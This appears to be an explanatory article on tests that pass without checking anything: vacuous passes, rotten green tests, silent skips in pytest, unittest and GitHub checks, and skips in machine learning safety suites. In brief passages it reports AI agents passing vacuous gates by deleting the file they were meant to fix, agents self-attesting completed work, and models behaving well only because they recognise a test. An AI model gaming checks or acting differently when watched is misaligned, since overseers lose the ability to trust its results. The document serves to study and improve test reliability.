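# Safety tests that pass without testing anything: vacuous passes and silent skips in machine learning test suites

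## What does a passing test show, and when does it show nothing?

A vacuous pass is a passing test result that would have occurred whether or not the tested property held. The test may have had nothing to check, the test software may have skipped it, or it may have run on a stand-in instead of the component it was meant to test. In the test results, a vacuous pass looks like any other pass. Researchers in hardware and software verification have studied the problem since the 1990s. It now also occurs in evaluations of AI systems, where passing safety tests can be part of the argument for releasing a model.

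### The parts of a test

A test is a program that runs other software on a chosen input and checks the output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) lists four parts: the input, the system under test, the output, and the test oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can run the function on 1900, but checking the answer requires a separate source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, which the oracle supplies.

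An oracle can be a person, a script, or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). In ordinary software it is usually an assertion, a statement that compares the actual result with the expected one and fails the test if they differ. Most tests also have preconditions, which must hold before the test can check what its name describes, such as a loaded file, a running server, or a working sandbox.

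In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues say that a practical test needs at least one stimulus to the system, followed by at least one observation. A test that loops over an empty list does not meet this minimum.

Here is a small safety test in Python. It checks that a chat service's content filter blocks requests the service is supposed to refuse.

```python
import json
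from chat_client import send   # calls the real chat service

def test_filter_blocks_disallowed_requests():
    with open("disallowed_requests.json") as f:
        requests = json.load(f)
    for request in requests:
        reply = send(request)
        assert reply.blocked, f"not blocked: {request}"
```

The test reads a file of disallowed requests, say 200 of them, into a list. It sends each one to the service and gets back a reply with a field called `blocked`, which is true if the filter stopped the request. The last line asserts that `blocked` is true. If a single request gets through, the assertion fails, the test stops, and the report shows which one it was. If all 200 are blocked, the function finishes without an error, and the test runner (the program that finds tests and executes them) counts a pass. Python has no separate signal for success here, so a pass means only that nothing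 failed. Changing almost any one line of this test can make it pass for the wrong reason.

Evaluations of AI systems have the same parts under other names. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a single test is a "task", each attempt at it is a "trial", and the logic that scores the attempt is a "grader", which may contain several assertions. The evaluation harness is the software that feeds tasks to the system, runs them, records the steps, grades the results and adds up the scores. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar structure. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, an Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that grades them. In the Python test, the JSON file is the dataset, `send` does the solver's work, and the assertion is the scorer.

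A test is safety-relevant if its failure would reveal a harmful behaviour or a broken safeguard. The filter test is safety-relevant, but a test that the chat window shows the right font is not. The distinction matters because users are less likely to catch what a bad safety test misses. They quickly complain about a broken search box, even if its tests passed. But when a content filter stops blocking, ordinary users see no change, and the few who do have little reason to report it, so for many safeguards the test is the only way to detect a failure.

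### Vacuity in logic and in model checking

A statement about every member of a group is false only if some member is a counterexample. An empty group has no counterexamples, so any such statement about it is true. Logicians call these statements vacuously true. For example, "every crocodile in this office has been vaccinated" is true if there are no crocodiles in the office. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, `all([])` evaluates to `True`, and a `for` loop over an empty list never runs its body. If the filter test is given an empty file, it passes because the claim that the filter blocked every request in the file is vacuously true.

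The people who first treated vacuous passes as an engineering problem worked on model checking, a technique that examines every possible run of a hardware or software design to determine whether a formally stated property holds. A standard example is "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which might be required of a circuit that shares a resource between components. In temporal logic, this is written AG(request → AF grant), which means that whenever a request occurs on any path, a grant eventually follows on every continuation. A design whose request line is dead satisfies this property because no request ever occurs.

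Ilan Beer and colleagues formalised the problem in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the method in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). According to the article's abstract, when a property fails, a model checker produces a counterexample that an engineer can study, but most tools produce nothing further when the property holds, so the result people want comes with less evidence than a failure does.

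The remedy is to alter part of the formula and check again. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the definition that Beer's group used: a formula is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula leaves the result unchanged. There are too many replacements to try them all, but for a part like "grant" it is enough to try "false", because that is the strictest possible replacement. The altered formula requires every request to be followed by something impossible, so only a design in which no request ever occurs can satisfy it. If the altered formula still holds, the original pass did not depend on the grants.

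If the altered formula fails, the counterexample is a run in which a request occurs. Since the original property holds, a grant must follow that request. The engineer therefore also gets a concrete example of the property at work, which a "yes" alone doesn't provide.

These checks take little computation. *LASA* (2025) reproduces a bound showing that checking a formula for vacuity takes at most about as much computation as one ordinary check multiplied by the formula's length. *LASA* applies this 1990s technique to chip security properties written with the help of a language model.

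The same trick works on the Python test. Replacing `reply.blocked` with `False` should make the test fail on the first request. If it still passes, the assertion never ran. This check can show that the assertion runs, but not that `reply.blocked` is ever false, so it would miss a stand-in service that answers "blocked" to everything. To catch that, one has to break the filter and see whether the test fails, which is the idea behind mutation testing.

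*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the concept to AI agents, meaning models that work through a task in many steps with tools. A "gate" is a check that decides whether an agent's work is finished, and the paper calls a gate vacuous if it is "satisfied by the absence of the thing it checks". An agent can pass such a gate on its first attempt by deleting the file it was supposed to fix. The researchers found 47 of these gates in their own catalogue, in code that had shipped and passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from its own list of genuine references, so a made-up case attributed to an unknown series of law reports didn't match the pattern and went unchecked. The count covers one group's code and is weak evidence about anyone else's, though this group cares enough about verification to write proofs about it.

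### What a pass is worth

Medicine has a standard way to say how informative a test result is. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, explain that each result has its own likelihood ratio: how many times more (or less) likely that result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For a safety test, the ratio that belongs to a pass is

P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)

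How much a passing test shows depends on the probability that an unsafe system passes divided by the probability that a safe system passes. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the pass. A ratio near 0 means that unsafe systems hardly ever pass, so a pass is very reassuring. A vacuous test passes whether or not the system is safe, so its ratio is exactly 1 and the odds don't change.

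Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions of the chat service have a faulty filter, so the chance of a fault before testing is 10%. The test catches 80% of faults and never fails a sound version. It therefore fails 80 of the faulty versions and passes the other 20, along with all 900 sound ones. Of the 920 versions that pass, 20 are faulty, or about 2.2%.

If the harness silently skips half of the runs at random and records each skip as a pass, 50 of the 100 faulty versions go untested. The test misses 10 of the other 50, so 60 of the 960 versions that pass are faulty, or 6.25%. If the test is vacuous, all 1,000 versions pass and 100 of them are faulty, so the chance of a fault after a pass is 10%, the same as before testing.

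Skipped tests are more misleading when they fall mostly on broken software than when they are random. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied the automated checks on a deployed AI agent that builds interactive content on request. Some of those checks load the finished build in a browser and probe it. Over four runs, the harness skipped its probes on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. It logged each skipped build as unsafe to probe and recorded every skip as a pass. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because the four runs share one harness and may overlap in the builds they sampled, and the label "broken" rests partly on an AI judge. Still, one would expect broken software to be skipped more often wherever it tends to crash the tool testing it.

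At Xu's rates, the filter test would skip only 1.7% of all runs, but the chance of a fault after a pass would rise from 2.2% to 3.5%. If the same share of runs were skipped at random, it would rise only to 2.3%.

| What happens to the runs | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every run executes | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Skips at Xu's rates (16.1% of faulty, 0.1% of sound) | 0.33 | 3.5% |
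| Half of all runs skipped at random | 0.6 | 6.25% |
| The test is vacuous | 1 | 10% |

A pass can be weak evidence even when the test really ran, especially if the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result, obtained within a given budget, can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. Its worked comparison sets one rate of harm against a rate half as large. Suppose one filter lets through 1 disallowed request in 1,000 and another lets through 1 in 2,000. If 100 disallowed requests are properly sent and all are blocked, the likelihood ratio between the worse filter and the better one is (0.999/0.9995)^100, or about 0.95, which is close to the ratio of 1 that a vacuous test would give. It would take about 4,600 blocked requests in a row to bring the ratio down to 0.1.

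Nobody knows these probabilities well. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that relied heavily on behavioural evaluations. The reviewers considered using likelihood ratios to weigh those evaluations but gave no point estimates, because the likelihoods were "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Only a vacuous pass avoids this problem. Its likelihood ratio is 1 whatever one believes about the system, so reviewers can give it no weight without estimating anything.

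The same conclusion follows without prior probabilities. For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. A vacuous test could not have refuted anything. In *Severe Testing* (2019), Mayo distinguishes the goal of finding well-tested claims from that of finding highly probable ones, and in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) she contrasts her severity requirement with tests built on Bayes factors, the kind of ratio used above. A filter with a 99% prior chance of working probably works even if its only test is vacuous, but it is still untested. Someone who reads "passed" in a release report will usually assume that somebody checked.

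### What must hold for a pass to inform

For the filter test's pass to say anything about the filter, five things have to be true:

1. The test runner collected the test and ran it, all the way to the assertion. (*Rotten Green Tests A First Analysis* gives the name "rotten green" to passing tests whose assertions never execute.)
2. The precondition held. The file had requests in it, and they were the intended ones.
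3. The requests reached the real system, with the filter that users will face.
4. The oracle formed a verdict. Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, one that may have no answer for some inputs, and somebody has to decide what the harness records when no answer comes.
5. That verdict could have been a failure.

A check can satisfy the first four and still fail to detect the fault it was written for. Xu's suite included a detector for blank screens, a fault that users describe directly. People labelled 239 builds from screenshots, 90 as blank and 149 as acceptable, and the detector fired on none of them. It sampled a sparse grid of points and reported a blank screen only if every sampled point had nearly the same colour, which evidently did not happen on the screens people called blank. Because the detector caught none of the 90, Xu can put an upper bound of 3.3% on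 the share of blank screens it would catch. Its passes were vacuous for practical purposes, but this could not be seen from the pass-or-fail record.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe another way a test can become unable to fail, which they call self-attestation. The test applies a strict standard, but to a value supplied by the party being judged. In an example from Anthropic, an agent can say it has booked a flight, but what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. The Python test has this problem to a small degree, because the service itself sets the `blocked` field. If the service set the flag and sent the harmful answer anyway, the test would pass.

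### Three neighbouring problems

A flaky test gives different results from run to run on unchanged code. A vacuous test passes every time, so a search for flaky tests won't find it. Rerunning a flaky test until it passes also makes a pass less informative. Suppose each run independently has an 80% chance of catching a fault. If a team accepts any pass in three attempts, a faulty filter gets through 49% of the time, and the chance of a fault after a pass rises from 2.2% to 5.1%. Requiring all three attempts to pass lowers that chance to about 0.09%. Anthropic uses pass@k for at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for success in all of them. For a safeguard, pass^k is nearly always the better measure.

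A test can also run, reach the system and compare the result with the wrong expected value. A test asserting that 1900 was a leap year passes only if the function is broken, so its pass is evidence of a fault and the likelihood ratio is above 1. More often, the error gets in when someone derives the expected values from what the code does today. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle catches later changes but misses any bug that is already present. If a team used last month's filter outputs as its expected results, any mistakes in those outputs would count as correct, and fixing them would make the test fail.

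Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Such a test did run and could have failed, but the good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

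## How can a test pass without running its assertions?

Most test frameworks record failures and count everything else as a pass. Without its formatting and timing code, a Python test runner does roughly this:

```python
try:
    test()
except Exception as error:
    report_failure(test, error)
else:
    report_pass(test)
```

A failed assertion raises an exception, which the runner catches and reports, but this code doesn't count how many assertions ran. In *Rotten Green Unit Tests*, a talk to developers of the LLVM compiler project, Robinson (2021) likewise said that a "green" (passing) test is one that doesn't fail, because passing is the default.

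This is why the filter test passes when its file of requests is empty. The loop body holds both the call to `send` and the only assertion, so the runner reports a pass although no request ever left the machine. One line before the loop prevents this:

```python
    assert len(requests) == 200
```

A plain `assert requests` would catch the empty file, but the exact count also catches a file that lost half its entries.

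Empty loops like this turn up in well-maintained software. Robinson found one in LLVM's tests, where a loop asserted that every group in a list had exactly one member, but the list was always empty. The repaired test asserts that the list is empty, so the old version would have misled anyone who read it to learn how the code behaves. Alibaba's Sentinel library had a test with the same fault, which is the code example in Test Smell Catalog's *Rotten Green Test* entry.

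*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that lasted for years in Pharo, a programming language descended from Smalltalk. The test writes a collection to a stream, and is then meant to split the resulting text into pieces and compare each piece with the original element. But it reads the text from a variable that is always an empty string. Splitting an empty string gives no pieces, so the loop containing the only assertion never runs. Someone reported this as a bug in February 2013. The test passed, the maintainers closed the report without changing anything, and the test was still there at the end of 2017.

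Delplanque and colleagues consider such a test worse than no test. If a method has no test, a coverage tool (which records the lines of code that a test run executes) might reveal that no test runs the method. A rotten test runs the method, so the coverage report shows no gap.

### Four kinds of rotten green test

*RTj*, a tool for Java (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019), sorts rotten green tests into four categories. Small variants of the filter test can illustrate these categories.

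In a context-dependent test, the assertion sits in a branch that the run didn't take:

```python
def test_filter_blocks_one_request():
    reply = send(DISALLOWED_REQUEST)
    if reply.status == "ok":
        assert reply.blocked
```

Suppose a test runs its assertions only if a service returns the status "ok". If an update to the service changes that status to "success", the assertions never run and the test always passes. Similarly, a test in Apache Flink, a data-processing system, had assertions that depended on a condition that was false on every run. Adding an `else` branch that fails the test would expose the problem.

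A skip test returns before it reaches its assertions:

```python
def test_filter_blocks_one_request():
    # Do not run without an API key.
    if "CHAT_API_KEY" in os.environ:
        return
    assert send(DISALLOWED_REQUEST).blocked
```

A test can pass without running its assertions if a guard makes it return early. Delplanque and colleagues found ten tests of Pharo's compiler in which the guard's condition was backwards. A comment explained that the test needed the program's source code, but the guard below it returned whenever the source code was available. Another Pharo test fetched a web page and returned early if the server answered with a redirect, which the server at that address did. A bare `return` counts as a pass, whereas an explicit skip marker would have let the test runner report the skip.

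The fully rotten category takes in the unexecuted assertions that fit none of the others. The usual case is a loop with nothing to loop over, as in the filter test with its empty file. Reduced to the essentials, that test is:

```python
def test_filter_blocks_disallowed_requests():
    for request in []:
        assert send(request).blocked
```

RTj classifies a test as context-dependent if the unexecuted assertion is inside an `if` statement, and as fully rotten if it is inside any other construct.

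The remaining category, missed fail, is much less worrying:

```python
def test_empty_request_is_rejected():
    try:
        send("")
    except ValueError:
        return
    assert False    # pytest.fail("accepted an empty request") is clearer
```

This test works. It returns if the service rejects the empty request and fails at `assert False` if the service accepts it. Because `assert False` always fails, RTj suggests replacing it with the framework's `fail` function. But if `assert False` were inside the `try` block and the handler caught every `Exception`, the handler would also catch the assertion's error. The assertion would then run but couldn't fail the test, and a search for unexecuted assertions would miss it.

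Reading a test carefully doesn't always reveal that it is rotten. Five other tests of Pharo's compiler looked fine in the source, and one of them simply created an object and made an assertion about it. They were meant to check a feature that rewrites compiled code while a program runs. A bug in that feature inserted an early return into the compiled tests before the assertions, so the assertions never ran.

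### How a detector finds them

Delplanque and colleagues built a detector called DrTest. It compares the assertions a test contains with the assertions that actually ran:

1. It starts from the framework's assertion primitives, the methods that do the actual checking. Pharo has two.
2. It looks for helpers. Developers often move assertions into a shared method, so a test can check something without containing an assertion itself. DrTest goes through the non-test methods of the test class, including inherited ones, and marks those that call a primitive. Then it marks the methods that call a marked method, and repeats this until it finds no more.
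3. It wraps every primitive and helper in code that sets a flag and then runs the original.
4. It runs the tests one at a time, clearing the flags before each.
5. It considers only the tests that passed. A test that contains an assertion or a helper call, but during which no assertion ran, is rotten. If a helper ran without reaching its assertion, DrTest flags the helper.

A smoke test contains no assertions, either directly or through helpers, and checks only that the code runs without crashing. DrTest does not flag smoke tests, because a developer may have written one on purpose. Its report lists the test class as well as the method, since an inherited test can work in one subclass and be rotten in another.

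The 2018 version recorded only whether any assertion had run during a test, so it did not flag a test if even one had. If the filter test had started with `assert requests is not None`, an empty list would have satisfied that assertion, and the 2018 version would not have detected that the loop body below never ran. A 2019 paper, also titled *Rotten Green Tests*, describes a version that tracks each call site, meaning each place in the code that calls an assertion.

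Robinson adapted the idea to Google Test, a widely used C++ testing framework. Its assertions are macros, short names that the compiler expands into longer code, so changing the macros changes every test that uses them. Robinson's version keeps a record of each assertion's file and line number and marks the record when the assertion runs. When the test program exits, it lists the assertions that did not run.

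When Robinson presented the work on LLVM's forum in *Rotten Green Tests project*, another developer pointed out that an ordinary coverage tool could find the same lines. Robinson agreed, but replied that clearly nobody had ever done so. The practical advantage is that a developer sees the warning while writing the test, instead of years later or never.

### How common they are

In 2018, Delplanque and colleagues ran DrTest on eight parts of the Pharo system. Their counts add up to 34 rotten tests out of 14,539, or about 0.2%, and seven of the eight parts had at least one. Judging by their descriptions, about 20 of the 34 were real mistakes. Many of the others skipped their assertions deliberately, for example because a guard restricts an inherited test to certain subclasses.

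The 2019 study found 294 rotten tests among 19,905 in mature Pharo projects, or about 1.5%. The finer tracking, which now flags a test for a single unexecuted assertion, probably explains part of the increase, but the two studies also covered different amounts of code. *Rotten Green Tests* reports no missed cases for the new version, but some false positives caused by conditional checks and by tests shared between several contexts.

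Martinez and colleagues ran RTj on 67 popular Java projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found 427 rotten tests in 26 of the projects:

| Category | Rotten tests | Share | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 253 | 59% | 18 |
| Fully rotten | 110 | 26% | 16 |
| Skip | 48 | 11% | 6 |
| Missed fail | 16 | 4% | 6 |

The total of 427 somewhat overstates the danger. It includes missed fails, which RTj flags without checking whether the assertion ran and which are mostly a matter of style. Some of the tests that RTj labels context-dependent are harmless too. For example, one test in the StreamEx library has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions, so no single run could execute both. A single project, OptaPlanner, accounts for 111 of the 427 cases, nearly all of them context-dependent.

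Members of the Pharo and Java teams later searched about 100 mature projects in each of Java, Pharo and Python. They found similar categories of rotten green tests in all three languages. In Pharo and Python, they also found bugs that rotten tests had hidden. These bugs are better evidence of harm than any of the counts, because a rotten test does no damage until there is a bug in the code it should check.

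*Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (Robinson, 2023) describes the extended C++ framework, which found 183 rotten assertions in LLVM's unit tests and one in Google Test's own suite. These are individual assertions, so the number isn't comparable with the counts of tests above. Most of the repairs prompted by Robinson's earlier prototype were to loops that ran zero times and cases that the program could never reach. The prototype also exposed tests with missing setup calls, one test that "does nothing", according to the bug report, and gaps in a supposedly "exhaustive" test.

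The extended Google Test can give false alarms on parameterised tests, which run the same code once for each of several values. Suppose the filter test runs once per language and one of its assertions applies only to German. A run with the French requests correctly skips that assertion, but a detector may still report it. The other main sources of false alarms in Robinson's prototype were tests that a developer had disabled and checks made during the run, such as whether the machine uses Windows. Because some false alarms looked impossible to remove, Robinson switched the reports off in LLVM's automated runs. Developers who start a test program by hand still see them. That is a reasonable compromise for a compiler, but a test that becomes rotten later can go unreported until someone runs it by hand.

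The extended Google Test also misses rotten assertions in helpers. Many tests may share an assertion inside a helper, and once any test reaches it, the tool counts it as executed for all of them.

Nobody seems to have published a rate of rotten tests for machine learning projects. Apache Mahout, a machine learning library in the Java sample, had seven rotten tests, five of them with early returns. At the 2019 Pharo rate, a suite of 200 tests would contain about three rotten ones. That is a nuisance in most software, but in a safety suite any of the three could be the only check on a safeguard.

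### Other test smells, and whether they matter

Rotten green tests belong to a larger family of test smells, patterns in test code that tend to make tests less reliable or less informative. The first catalogue, from 2001, listed 11 smells and left this one out. Silva, Bezerra and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Test Smells Across Programming Languages*, count 213 across 117 papers. Five of them are close relatives of the rotten green test:

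| Smell | Pattern | Can it produce a vacuous pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional test logic | The test contains conditions that decide what runs | Yes, if the run takes a path without assertions |
| Empty test | The test contains no executable statements | Always |
| Unknown test | The test contains no assertions | Yes, for any fault that doesn't cause a crash |
| Redundant assertion | The assertion is always true or always false | Yes, if it is always true |
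| Ignored test | A marker tells the runner not to run the test | Only if someone counts the skip as a pass |

A tool can find most of these from the source text alone. Detecting a rotten green test generally requires running it.

Developers don't worry much about most test smells. For *Developers' perception on the severity of test smells*, Campos, Rocha and Machado (2021) wrote to the developers of 90 Java projects and interviewed the six who agreed, showing each one examples from their own project. Of the 48 severity ratings they gave, 42 were "low". Both empty tests were rated "low", although they came from a project with only seven tests. One of the two unknown tests was rated "low" and the other "middle". In *Insights from the Field* (2024), Empty Test was among the five smells that students most often called harmless, while only about 2% called conditional test logic harmless.

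This relaxed attitude seems right for many smells. Silva and colleagues found that the literature discusses Assertion Roulette (several assertions without explanatory messages) and Eager Test (one test that calls many methods) the most, but developers consider neither very serious. The most critical smells in their study were Ignored Test, Sleepy Test (a test that waits for a fixed time), Mystery Guest (a test that depends on an outside resource such as a file) and Resource Optimism (a test that assumes the resource is there). The filter test has the last two.

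However, these studies mostly don't measure missed faults. Campos and colleagues define severity as harm to the test code, and they asked about maintainability. Silva and colleagues combine developers' opinions with effects on maintenance. An empty test is very easy to maintain, so a low severity rating is fair by these measures, but it doesn't show whether the test will miss a bug. Rotten green tests do let bugs through, as the hidden bugs in Pharo and Python show.

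### Tests written by models

AI coding agents now write many tests. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes that five agents had made to test files on GitHub, and classed 80.2% of them as having weak assertions or none. The share of newly created test files with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

The 80.2% is not a rate of vacuous tests, because it can include tests that work properly. The researchers looked only at the lines an agent had added, so a small edit to a file full of good assertions could count as having none. Their "weak" class also includes tests that only check whether something is true, without comparing values. This makes `assert reply.blocked` weak, although it is the right check for a content filter. The figures for new files avoid the problem with small edits but still count such checks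 as weak. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now well out of date.

People seem to leave assertions out of tests at least as often as coding agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Tests added with an agent's help were more likely to contain an oracle (a check on the result, such as an assertion) than tests that people added alone, with an odds ratio of 1.71. The differences in test smells were borderline. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (2026) used a detector for ten common smells and also found largely comparable test quality, with negligible differences even where they were statistically significant.

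The kinds of smell in a test suite may depend on which model wrote it. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports 512 smells in model-written test suites. Only Amazon Q Developer produced unknown tests. Conditional test logic appeared even in Llama's tests, which had the fewest kinds of smell.

None of these studies ran the tests against broken software. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, comes closer. Its developers had an agent write the benchmark's tests and ran them on a trivially incorrect dummy program. On average, 18.5% of the tests for a task passed. Many such tests run their assertions but check too little, such as only whether the program exited without an error, so this rate covers more than rotten green tests. The developers then added a linter, a tool that flags suspicious patterns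 in code, and had the agent revise the flagged tests. They also gave the agent its tests' results on the real program and the dummy. The average fell to 3.7%, and the developers deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

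## How does a skipped test come to count as a pass?

A bare `return` hides a missing check from the test runner, but an explicit skip does not. The runner records the test as skipped, usually with a reason. That information can still get lost before anyone decides whether to release the software. Here is the filter test with a skip condition:

```python
import os
import pytest

@pytest.mark.skipif("CHAT_API_KEY" not in os.environ,
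                    reason="needs CHAT_API_KEY")
def test_filter_blocks_disallowed_requests():
    ...   # same body as before
```

The test needs a key to reach the chat service. Suppose someone renames that key on the build server, the machine that runs the tests on every change to the code (a practice called continuous integration, or CI). The variable `CHAT_API_KEY` no longer exists, and the following happens:

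1. pytest, a widely used Python test framework, loads the test file and evaluates the condition. The condition is true, so pytest never calls the function.
2. pytest records the result as "skipped". Its output includes a count of skipped tests, but it prints the reason only if someone has asked for it, for example with the option `-rs`.
3. pytest returns an exit code, which is a single number for the whole run. Here it is 0, meaning success.
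4. The build server reads the 0 and marks the job as successful.
5. The code-hosting site sees a successful job and lets developers merge the change.

The skip still appears in the log, but the build server's green tick and any release report based on it don't show that the check did not run. It is therefore a silent skip for anyone who reads only the tick or the report.

The loss happens at step 3. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven codes, including 0 if all tests passed, 1 if some failed and 5 if pytest found no tests. None is for skips, and a run in which pytest skips every test also exits with 0. This is deliberate. According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail*, the skip and xfail markers let developers deal with tests that can't run "while keeping the test suite green", and pytest leaves out the details of these tests by default to keep the output short.

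Another marker, `xfail`, is for tests that a developer expects to fail, perhaps because of a known bug. By default, such a test doesn't fail the suite, whether it fails or unexpectedly passes. With the setting `run=False`, pytest doesn't run it at all. If a team marked the filter test `xfail` while working on a known hole in the filter, the build would still pass with the hole open.

### Runs with nothing but skips

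Framework developers disagree about what should happen when a run consists entirely of skips. Python's built-in framework, unittest, has changed its behaviour twice.

In 2019 Matěj Cepl, a maintainer of Python packages for the openSUSE operating system, complained that packagers were running unittest on projects that used a different framework. Unittest found no tests and exited with 0, so the packages seemed to have been tested on every build. Cepl asked whether a run in which no test passes could count as a failure. Reedy (2019), in *unittest*, argued against a broad change because some parts of Python work only on certain operating systems, and no single system can run all of Python's own tests. A module that skips everything on the wrong system therefore "must not fail the test suite". Reedy advised people to read the details and judge for themselves.

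Python 3.12 then began to return exit code 5 when no tests ran, including when unittest had skipped them all. *3.12 starts to return an error*, a report by the developer fishy, describes how this affected Apache Thrift, a library that lets programs communicate with each other. One Thrift file contained 11 tests of encrypted connections, and its developers had skipped them all with a note that a failing test needed repair. Python 3.11 printed "OK (skipped=11)", while Python 3.12.1 printed "NO TESTS RAN" and the build stopped. To get the build going again, fishy added a dummy test that would run. The error had been correct, because nothing in the file was checking encrypted connections, and the dummy test replaced it with a vacuous pass.

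On 9 January 2024, Python went back to exit code 0 for runs in which every test is skipped. Rivera explained in *unittest runner* that code 5 was meant to detect test suites that unittest had failed to find, and that unittest can't skip a test it hasn't found. An example in Python's documentation now shows the output for four skipped tests as "Ran 4 tests" and "OK (skipped=4)", although none of the four checked anything.

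Catch2, a C++ framework, instead returns a non-zero exit code when every test case in a run is skipped, as it does when no test cases run, according to *Explicitly skipping, passing, and failing tests at runtime*. Developers can turn this off with a flag.

| Framework | Some skips, the rest pass | Every test skipped | No tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| unittest in 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
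| unittest in Python 3.12.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| unittest since January 2024 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Catch2 | 0 | not 0 | not 0 |

Apple added an explicit skip, XCTSkip, to its XCTest framework in 2020. Addario-Turner (2020), in *XCTSkip your tests*, gives the example of a test that needs an iPad but is running on an iPhone. Before XCTSkip, a developer could make the test return early, which counted as a pass, or report a failure. The pass would suggest that the code worked when nobody had checked it, while the failure would make someone spend time investigating a problem nobody had found. XCTSkip gives such tests a third result, marked with a grey icon. In Apple's development tool, developers can list all the skips and see the reason for each one on each device.

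Apple's and Reedy's reasoning is sound as long as some other machine runs the test. A Windows-only test that Linux skips does no harm if a Windows machine runs it the same day. But if the API key is missing from every machine, the filter test never runs. The exit code is the same in both cases because it reflects only one run on one machine. Catch2's stricter rule would reveal the missing key only if the filter test were alone in its run, because a single passing test, however trivial, brings the exit code back to 0.

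### How a required check can succeed without running

On GitHub, a project's maintainers can make a check "required", so that nobody can merge a pull request (a proposed change to the code) until the check succeeds. But GitHub counts a skipped job as a success. GitHub's *Status checks* states that a skipped job won't stop a merge "even if it is a required check".

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, whether a skipped check blocks a merge depends on what caused the skip. If a filter or a commit message skips a whole workflow (a file that defines one or more jobs), its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge. If a condition skips a single job, the job reports "Success". If a job depends on another job that failed, GitHub skips the dependent job, which then might not block the merge.

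The last case is the most worrying for a safety suite. Here is a typical arrangement:

```yaml
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: make build
  safety-tests:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: pytest tests/safety
```

Suppose the maintainers made `safety-tests` a required check but forgot `build`. If a change breaks the build, the safety tests never start, and the required check may no longer block the merge. A less serious fault that let the build finish could have made the tests fail and blocked the merge. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()` to the dependent job so that it runs even after a failure. The tests should then fail because they have nothing to test, unless they are written to skip when the build is missing.

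CircleCI, a company that runs builds for other developers, had also planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as "success". It dropped that plan because skips could have let changes bypass required checks, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* (2025). It decided to send GitHub no status for a skipped job, and CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration* confirms that the change is live. A merge has to wait while a required check has no status. This will sometimes hold up a harmless change, but someone will notice the delay and ask why, which nobody does when a check passes.

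### Why machine learning suites skip so much

Tests of machine learning software often need things that an ordinary build server doesn't have, such as a graphics processor (GPU), many gigabytes of model weights or a paid account with a model provider. Developers therefore write many skip conditions.

Hugging Face documents in detail how it skips tests in Transformers, its library for running and training language models. Contributors must mark a test `@slow` if it downloads model weights, loads a large dataset or takes more than a few seconds. *Writing model tests* explains that the build server skips these tests on pull requests and runs them every night. The fast tests mostly use tiny models with random weights, which are enough to check that a model saves, loads and returns output of the right shape. *Pull request checks* says the server also skips fast tests of code that the change doesn't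 affect. A maintainer starts the slow tests on a GPU once the change is under review.

This arrangement makes sense for a large library, since downloading every model for every spelling correction would be impractical, but it can delay safety tests. A model's refusals come from its trained weights, so a model with random weights can't show whether they still work. In a suite organised like this one, any test of how a trained model behaves will be slow, and the automatic checks on a pull request will skip it. If nobody starts the slow tests during the review, they first run at night, possibly after the merge.

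Some skips are unavoidable. Hugging Face's *Testing* lists one marker for tests that need at least two GPUs and another for tests that need fewer than two. No single machine can run both kinds, so every run of the suite skips some tests. A skip that shouldn't be there is harder to spot among these expected ones.

Tests can also be skipped because an account or package is missing. Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models, skips all its integration tests for NVIDIA's hosted models if the NVIDIA key isn't set. AG2, a library for building AI agents, may automatically skip the tests for its optional modules if the packages they need aren't installed. Other tests need gated model weights, which people can download only after getting permission. In llmcompressor, a library for compressing models, a skip condition for such tests was too strict and wrongly skipped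 them on changes from outside contributors.

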